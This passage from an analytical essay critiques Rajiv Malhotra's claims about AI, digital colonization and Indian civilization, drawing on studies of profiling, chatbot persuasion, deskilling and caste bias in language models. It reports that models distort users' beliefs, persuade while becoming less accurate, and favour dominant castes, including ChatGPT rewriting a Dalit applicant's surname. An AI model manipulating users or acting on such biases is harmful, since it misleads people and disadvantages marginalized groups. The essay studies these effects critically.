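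Indian developers who download Chinese models to avoid American ones may still depend on Chinese companies to keep sharing them, and on American chips. Sashikumaar Ganesan, who is building a scientific model in Bengaluru, told Shaastra that the providers may stop sharing once they have gathered enough data and improvements. American chip policy could also slow the release of new Chinese models. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Chinese lab Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double if it loses access to such computing power entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten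 Chinese AI model development* (2026).

Malhotra's premise that a lead in AI compounds is harder to defend. He told the panel that IBM's Watson represented thousands of years of human work and would be hard to replicate, but in 2022 IBM agreed to sell much of its Watson health business. Sarvam, a Bengaluru company, trained its own language model within months, according to Business Today's *India's Sovereign AI Breakthrough* (2026). A head start in AI can disappear quickly, though India has not yet caught up with the leaders.

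### China and hard power

The fifth premise depends mainly on Malhotra's account of China. He argues that China copied the American system in which the military, industry and universities fund one another's research, and put it under the control of the Communist Party and the army. He calls China the leading contender to build the world's foremost AI-based military-industrial complex and compares its role to that of the European colonizers. He thinks India's restrictions on Chinese investment can slow China's influence but do not improve Indian technology.

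Malhotra thinks that Indians rely too much on soft power, the ability to attract and persuade, which is "always contingent on hard power". According to a review reproduced on his website, his evidence comes from the epics, in which Rama could not persuade Ravana to yield and Krishna could not persuade Duryodhana, so both turned to war. These stories illustrate that persuasion can fail, which few strategists would deny, but they cannot show that AI will decide future wars.

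Digital dependence would not necessarily lead to conquest. Unlike the kingdoms that fell to the East India Company, India has nuclear weapons, which even a rival with better software would have to reckon with. Malhotra also said in the 2022 interview that India's government would be secure "nationally", partly because of the country's favourable location. A more plausible danger is that a rival would coerce India in a crisis by using stolen secrets or threatening to withdraw a service. At a book launch in 2023, Malhotra gave the example of quantum computers that could break security codes, which he said would give China or the United States an advantage, even if only briefly.

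### Malhotra's remedies and India's progress

Malhotra's most original proposal is to charge for data. He says that when a drug company isolates a useful molecule from a plant that a forest community has long used as medicine, the community can claim a percentage of the proceeds even though it never held a patent. He calls big data the "raw material for discovering algorithms" and argues that those who supply it should likewise share in the profits.

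The comparison is imperfect because chemists can trace a drug to one plant, while a language model learns from billions of documents and nobody can easily tell which of them generated the revenue. The amounts might also be small. For illustration, if a company earned $10 billion a year from a model and set aside 2% for all its data suppliers, and India had supplied 5% of the data, India would receive $10 million a year, less than one cent per citizen. Payment makes more sense for a collection that a buyer cannot get elsewhere, such as recordings of a rare language.

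Malhotra later said at the launch of *The Power of Future Machines* that he had complained to people at OpenAI about ChatGPT's bias, and that they had invited Indians to help train it. He argued that refusing would leave the bias in place, but accepting would mean working for free to improve a system that could then manipulate Indians more effectively.

Malhotra wants India to escape digital colonization by building its own operating system, search engine, social media and language models. He told the 2021 panel that the country needed an AI institute on the scale of the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, which is central to its nuclear programme. He also wants the defence ministry to fund university research, like the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, but without China's "heavy-handed approach". DARPA's early computer network is a good precedent, but Malhotra also credits the Pentagon with the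 transistor, which Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, invented in 1947 as part of its own research.

India has moved some way in this direction. Its national AI programme, the IndiaAI Mission, has a budget of $1.2 billion, according to the podcast listing for Eye on AI's *Why India Is Losing the AI Race*. That is about a quarter of the minimum cost P. R. Kumar gives for a single semiconductor plant. BharatGen has produced an assistant that explains Maharashtra's administrative orders in Marathi. This is close to what Vidyasagar wanted. He opposed a government AI policy and asked the state to provide tools, networks and interfaces in every Indian language.

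Private efforts have had mixed results. Sarvam released open models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters in 2026, while Krutrim, founded by Ola's Bhavish Aggarwal, gave up building foundational models and now sells cloud services and AI infrastructure. Krutrim's revenue for the 2026 fiscal year was 3 billion rupees, a little over $30 million. Neither company's models came close to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*, but a weaker model that nobody abroad can switch off is still useful in an emergency.

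Even the Indian projects rely on foreign hardware. Ganesan's model runs on tensor processing units, chips designed by Google, and an Indian Institute of Technology laboratory built its prototype for mapping and satellite data with Nvidia. Malhotra calls the hardware "mostly Chinese", which describes India's phones better than its AI chips, where American companies are stronger. The policy researcher Maya Sherman argues in Shaastra's *No country is fully sovereign in AI* (2026) that states can only manage their dependencies. BharatGen is trying to do so through Project Tapestry, in which seven countries build a shared model while each keeps its own data and computing power.

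Malhotra has not published the detailed plan he promised in the book. DNP India's *World Book Fair 2023* (2023) calls the essay collection a sequel, but he told the outlet that it was written "by not me, but other people". In a later interview with The Literature Today, he listed his current projects without mentioning a book on AI. His recent talks mostly repeat the warning. In Bharatvaarta's *India Is Losing the AI War*, he again blames the failure to build Indian platforms and calls for a Ministry of Civilization. In *India's Sovereignty in a Changing World Order*, an April panel discussion, Malhotra (2026) attributes India's dependence to its lack of research and intellectual property.

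### Data in Indian hands

Keeping data within the country gives power to whoever holds it there. Researchers at the German institute GIGA warn that Indians who refuse to hand over personal information can lose access to public services and places, and that surveillance without safeguards can become "a tool of exclusion and repression". Their article opens with the 2021 Kumbh Mela pilgrimage in Haridwar, where AI was used. Sherman likewise says AI sovereignty has become a way for governments to exert control.

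Indian conglomerates could gain as well. Ambani's campaign against data colonization would have favoured his own telecom company, Jio, which competes with foreign firms for Indian users and their data. Malhotra wants Jio to do more in AI, although he accuses India's new billionaires of being selfish and contributing little to the nation.

Vidyasagar raised the danger of a "surveillance state" at the panel, but in Banerjea's summary Malhotra responded by talking about IBM Watson. He partly addresses the danger elsewhere, writing that foreign owners do not have Indians' interests at heart "to the same extent" as those of their home countries. Indian voters and courts can also hold an Indian owner to account more easily. He has warned of a new "digital caste system" based on who controls the algorithms and who has privacy. That criticism would apply to Indian companies and officials too, but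 he offers no rules to restrain them. A pilgrim whose face goes into a database needs to know who may use the image and how to get it removed, and giving the contract to an Indian university would not settle either question.

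## Control of the mind and loss of the self

Malhotra worries about who holds Indians' data mainly because of what the holder could do to their minds and sense of self, the subjects of his third and fourth battlegrounds.

### From free services to digital deities

The process starts with free search, mail and social networks. The companies that offer them make their money from advertising, so they profit from predicting and changing what users do. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Power Quotes*, a selection of passages on Goodreads, Malhotra takes this part of the argument from Shoshana Zuboff, who wrote *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* and calls the companies' harvesting of data theft.

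According to *The 5 Battlegrounds*, online platforms try out various stimuli on users, store their reactions and build a map of each user's psychology, including weaknesses such as a susceptibility to flattery. For example, a woman in Pune might look at beach hotels during her lunch break. The platform would record her searches and which pop-up drew her away from the article she was reading. It could then show her a holiday offer with a warning that only three rooms remain. Her reaction would make the map more accurate whether or not she booked. Because her friends use the same platform, leaving it would become harder every year, and she would eventually rely on it to tell her what is true as well as what to buy.

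By then the platform has become what Malhotra calls a digital *devata*, or deity. He writes that Google is turning into a god that instantly supplies all knowledge, and that people show off how well they know the "rituals and tricks" of dealing with it. Users feel grateful for the free services, and teachers and traditional texts lose authority to whoever has the most followers.

Malhotra calls the effect on the public "moronization." At a conference in 2021, he described the perfect "moron" as someone who lets Netflix choose a film and lets a network decide whom to date and where to go on holiday. But he also writes that Indians habitually hand over responsibility to gurus, parents and public icons, which makes them easy to manipulate. The review in Manushi quotes him as saying that the moronization of the Indian masses began at least a thousand years ago. AI cannot have started something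 that old, and a return to traditional authority might preserve the deference he complains about.

The profiling Malhotra describes is real. He writes that people now accept that machines can know them better than a spouse or close friend. *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) tested a similar claim on 86,220 Facebook users who had filled in a personality questionnaire. A model using only their "likes" produced ratings that correlated with their own answers at 0.56, compared with 0.49 for a friend's ratings. With about 300 likes, it was as accurate as a spouse. But a correlation of 0.56 accounts for only about 31% of the variation between people. The study also measured accuracy against people's own answers, so it cannot support Malhotra's further claim that machines know individuals better than they know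 themselves.

### Skills, persuasion and choice

Malhotra uses "moronization" for three different things: people lose skills, companies persuade them, and they lose the power to choose. Any of these can happen without the others. A calculator weakens mental arithmetic without changing anyone's political views, and an advertisement can sway a person whose mental abilities are intact.

The evidence is strongest for the loss of skills. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students different kinds of help with mathematics. Those with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without it. A second version, which gave hints instead of answers, raised practice scores by 127% and did not significantly lower exam scores. Adults can have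 the same problem. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library. Those who had an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who worked by hand.

Malhotra says that moronization is "unlikely to reverse", but the Turkish experiment suggests that much depends on the tool's design. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, Kestin and colleagues (2025) found that Harvard physics students learned about twice as much from a carefully designed AI tutor as from a good class. These studies also cover weeks at most, so they provide little evidence on whether a generation's memory is "atrophying".

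Chatbots can also persuade. Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had 2,306 Americans talk to a model that argued for one of the 2024 presidential candidates. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards Trump. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by around 10 points.

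A much larger study undermines Malhotra's explanation of how this works. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Special training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions to pack in information also helped, though both made the models less accurate. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one percentage point. Malhotra thinks the psychological map gives platforms their power, but a stream of plausible factual claims worked better than tailoring. He could fairly reply that the researchers had only survey answers to work with, whereas Facebook has years of data on each user's behaviour.

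His third and most serious claim is that people will give up their free will and live "mostly in autopilot mode". Letting Netflix pick a film is poor evidence for this because the viewer can switch it off, but habit is better evidence. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) ran an experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. But many participants used a tool for limiting their own screen time when offered one, and cut back, which suggests that they could still make choices even though they had trouble acting on them.

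People may also hand over their moral and personal judgments. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the model might distort users' beliefs or values or act in their place. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but so many people now use AI that even a rare problem affects many of them. These cases were more common when people discussed relationships. Users tended to rate the riskier conversations more highly, which fits Malhotra's phrase "happy morons".

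### Western values in platforms and training data

Companies that rank or remove posts need a standard of what is normal and what is offensive, and Malhotra argues that this standard is Western. His best example, in AI and Faith's *A Dharma Perspective on Artificial Intelligence*, is the swastika, an auspicious sign for Hindus, Buddhists, Jains and Sikhs. It appears on shops, trucks and matchboxes in India, but a system that has learned from Western writing associates it with fascism, and he says platforms often ban posts that contain it. Malhotra is right to call this a bias, because moderators who cannot tell a shop blessing from a Nazi flag are making a plain error.

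He blames Wikipedia and colonial-era scholarship for teaching machines such errors. The Hindu American Foundation makes the same complaint in the Washington Examiner's *Wikipedia is training Google and AI to lie to you* (2026). *Generative AI has access to a small slice of human knowledge*, by a researcher at Cornell University, makes the milder argument that English and Western institutions dominated the early internet and left whole bodies of knowledge undigitized. On this account, Western sources have an advantage but are not necessarily wrong.

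Malhotra's example of the word "Aryan" shows why the difference matters. He rightly objects to the old theory of an Aryan race, since the Sanskrit *arya* means noble. But he also says that no scientific evidence supports any part of the story and that Indian scholars never accepted it. Bal Gangadhar Tilak, one of the modern Hindu leaders he defends in *Indra's Net*, placed the Aryans' original home in the Arctic. *The formation of human populations in South and Central Asia* (Narasimhan et al., 2019) used DNA from 523 ancient people to show that migrants with ancestry from the Eurasian steppe reached South Asia in the second millennium BCE. An Indian model that left out this migration would be less accurate than a Western one that included it.

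Malhotra also fears what the Breaking India forces could do with such systems. He names evangelists, Islamists and Maoists, and says their foreign sponsors can learn a community's "hot buttons", identify its leaders and feed it content that turns it against its neighbours. He thinks Hindus are especially vulnerable because they have no single holy book, so someone could train rival systems on different texts to divide believers. Manushi's *Has Artificial Intelligence endangered India?*, a summary of a video interview, lists missionaries' use of AI and the financier George Soros's supposed manipulation of Indian psychology among the topics, but gives no evidence for either.

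Ranking can affect hostility between groups. Piccardi and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, reordered the X feeds of 1,256 Americans for ten days. Showing fewer hostile political posts warmed their feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and showing more cooled them by a similar amount. The method could therefore work in India, but it would work equally well for an Indian political party, and the experiment does not show who is using it.

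### How models treat Indian castes and religions

Several tests have found that models favour Hindus and high castes. That would be surprising if the models had simply absorbed the outlook that Malhotra attributes to Western scholars, which is sympathetic to Dalits and suspicious of Hindu tradition.

*How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (Seth, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) compared census figures with the characters in 7,200 stories that GPT-4 Turbo generated about births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states. When the prompt simply asked for a story, Hindus were overrepresented in every state, as were the "general" castes, those outside the official categories for disadvantaged groups. In birth stories from Uttar Pradesh, the general castes' share of characters was 54 percentage points above their share of the population. Asking for a "different" story reduced the caste bias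 unevenly and the religious bias very little, except in Odisha.

The researchers suspect that the model exaggerates whatever is most common in its training data. If four in five accounts of Indian weddings described Hindus, a model that always chose the most likely option would describe only Hindu weddings. Hinduism Today's *Preserving Hindu Ethos in the Age of AI* (2025) urges Hindus to publish material that AI systems will absorb. This might improve how models explain Hindu ideas, but it would not make them include the Muslims and Dalits they leave out.

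In *FairI Tales*, Nawale, Khan and colleagues (2025), who work at Indian institutions, gave 14 models pairs of scenarios that differed only in the person's identity and asked which was more plausible. In scenarios about crime, models picked the version with a Dalit nearly 70% of the time and the version with a Brahmin less than 35%. In a related test, models tended to link major religions with bad events more than good ones, while Buddhists, Jains and Sufis fared better. This result could give Malhotra some support, but it concerns large religions in general and does not suggest a special prejudice against Hindus.

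*AMBEDKAR* (2025) reports a similar bias towards Brahmins and other dominant castes in GPT-4o and in DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model, so American ownership cannot fully explain it. The bias can also affect people who never mention caste. In Christopher's *OpenAI is huge in India. Its models are steeped in caste bias*, a Dalit sociologist describes asking ChatGPT to polish a fellowship application. ChatGPT also changed his surname from Singha to Sharma, a name associated with privileged castes.

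ThePrint's *Grok chooses Sanatan Dharma* reports that when Elon Musk's chatbot Grok was asked on X which religion it would choose as a human, Grok's answer was Sanatan Dharma, a traditional name for Hinduism. This points towards favour for Hinduism itself, but one answer to one user proves very little.

Newer models have replaced most of those in these studies, and the tests did not cover Sanskrit words or Indian history, where Malhotra's complaint is strongest. The studies mostly found that the models repeated India's own social hierarchy.

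### Algorithm and being

Malhotra's fourth battleground is a dispute about what a person is. Biological materialism, as he describes it, treats the body as organic hardware and sensations, emotions and thoughts as algorithms running on it. It also treats the self as only a useful idea, which survived because it helped creatures compete, much as a shared identity helps an army fight. Malhotra argues that AI gives this view prestige because engineers have now produced intelligent behaviour from algorithms alone.

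Vedanta, the school of Hindu philosophy Malhotra draws on, also regards the everyday self, or ego, as a false unity. Its followers try to dissolve the ego through knowledge, meditation, selfless action and devotion. They expect to find the Atman, a deeper, divine Self, where a materialist expects to find only physical parts. This search turns a person's attention inward, whereas Malhotra fears that virtual reality, wearables and eventually implants will keep it fixed on pleasures that someone else supplies. He concedes that the same technology could help people with depression.

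A machine that predicts behaviour does little to settle the dispute, because prediction requires only that behaviour be regular. A woman can predict what her husband will order in a restaurant without knowing whether he has a soul. Vedanta even gives some reason to expect people to be predictable, since it teaches that the ego is bound by its desires, and Malhotra himself calls the ego the "algorithmic self". Even a perfect model of the ego would not show whether the Atman exists. Failure to predict people would not support Vedanta either, since the weather is also hard to predict and that is no evidence that it has a self.

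AI weakens one old argument for an immaterial mind, that matter could never reason or use language. But Malhotra's case depends on consciousness, and he holds that no machine is conscious, however intelligent. On that premise, an intelligent machine cannot show that consciousness is an algorithm. His argument works better as a prediction that people impressed by AI will drift towards materialism, whether or not AI gives them good reason to.

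Teich found this chapter the weakest and objected to its suggestion that there is something good about keeping belief systems that predate science. He found the chapter on agency more realistic, though he thought "digital slavery" went too far. The worry about artificial pleasure doesn't depend on the metaphysics. In 1974 the American philosopher Robert Nozick made an argument that an atheist can accept. He imagined a machine that could give anyone any experience they liked, and said most people would refuse to plug in because they want to do things, not merely feel as if they had.

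Malhotra also thinks that AI refutes humanism. He argues that humanists put free individuals at the centre, and their science produced smart machines that are now taking away people's freedom. But if a company manipulates its customers, that shows only that their freedom is fragile, and a humanist would see it as a reason to restrain the company.

### Dharma as the alternative

Malhotra's remedy is dharma, by which he means the ethical and metaphysical foundation of Indian civilization. He says that people with this grounding are more aware of the consequences of their actions and harder to tempt. Researchers could test this, for example by comparing how much practising and non-practising Hindus use social media, but he cites no such comparison.

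In *AI ethics*, Nagaraj, a researcher at Malhotra's foundation, gives a more practical version. Nagaraj recalls a lecture in which Malhotra said that anyone who replaces something with AI must preserve its integrity and purpose. A *yajna*, or Vedic fire ritual, performed in virtual reality fails this test because its physical form is sacred. The test is useful well beyond religion; a school, for example, could apply it to essays. Nagaraj also complains that gurus are unaware of the issues and that AI ethics organizations ignore Hindu concerns. That may be changing. The Hindustan Times' *San Francisco dinner and 'morality push'* (2026) reports that Anthropic invited the Hindu monk Swami Sarvapriyananda to discuss AI ethics, although a non-disclosure agreement covers the details.

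Malhotra wonders whether India could use gamification, the platforms' method of shaping behaviour with points, rewards and rankings, to "install Vedic principles in society". The Manushi reviewer, who admires the book, sees a contradiction, because someone would have to write the principles down and enforce them as dogma, whereas dharma rests on the freedom to reason. Malhotra calls the principles "non-negotiable" but, the reviewer notes, acknowledges a conceptual difficulty in a footnote.

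His essay for AI and Faith strengthens the objection. In it, he praises dharma because no single book freezes it into dogma, and mentions that people often ask him which version of Hinduism he wants to promote. A gamified system would have to promote one version. It would also train people to act for rewards, which is what he accuses Facebook of doing. He could avoid much of this by making the system voluntary, so that a person who wanted to meditate daily could ask an app for reminders and delete it at will, but such a system would no longer install anything in society.

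### Decolonization and caste

Malhotra calls "decolonizing AI" an absolute necessity for India. Some scholars distrust this language when Hindu nationalists use it. Dheepa Sundaram, who teaches Hindu studies at the University of Denver, argues in *The neocolonial futurism of US Hindutva*, published in The Immanent Frame, that they borrow the vocabulary of oppressed peoples to deflect criticism of caste violence and hostility to Muslims. In her account, Malhotra's decolonized India would treat caste violence as a product of colonial interference and Muslims as outsiders. She is criticizing *Snakes in the Ganga*, which he wrote with Vijaya Viswanathan, not his book on AI.

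The review *Meera Nanda's Postcolonial Theory and the Making of Hindu Nationalism* describes a related criticism that does not mention Malhotra. Nanda argues that left-wing academics who dismissed science and universal reason as Western gave Hindu nationalists ready-made arguments. If each culture has its own facts, a village council that forbids marriage between castes can claim to have its own reasons too.

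Malhotra wants respect for differences and opposes imposing universalism of any kind. He complains that Hindus who try to decolonize the study of India "often get branded as nationalists". In the passage from *Indra's Net* on his website, he says scholars stir up division in the name of human rights and accuse anyone who defends India's unity of being a fascist. He also rejects the idea that Hinduism must be uniform, since prominent Hindus have always disagreed. According to Sundaram, he considers decolonization vital for India but thinks social justice politics exported from America hinders it.

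This is a better answer to the charge that he wants one fixed Hinduism than to the charge about caste. Foreign groups may exploit a Dalit's grievance, but the grievance can still be justified. Nagaraj calls caste an oppressive system "imported from the West". British censuses did harden caste categories, but Sanskrit law books ranked social groups many centuries before British rule. The history makes little difference to a Dalit applicant whose name a chatbot has changed. An Indian company that built its own model believing caste was a foreign invention would have less reason to check the model for this error.
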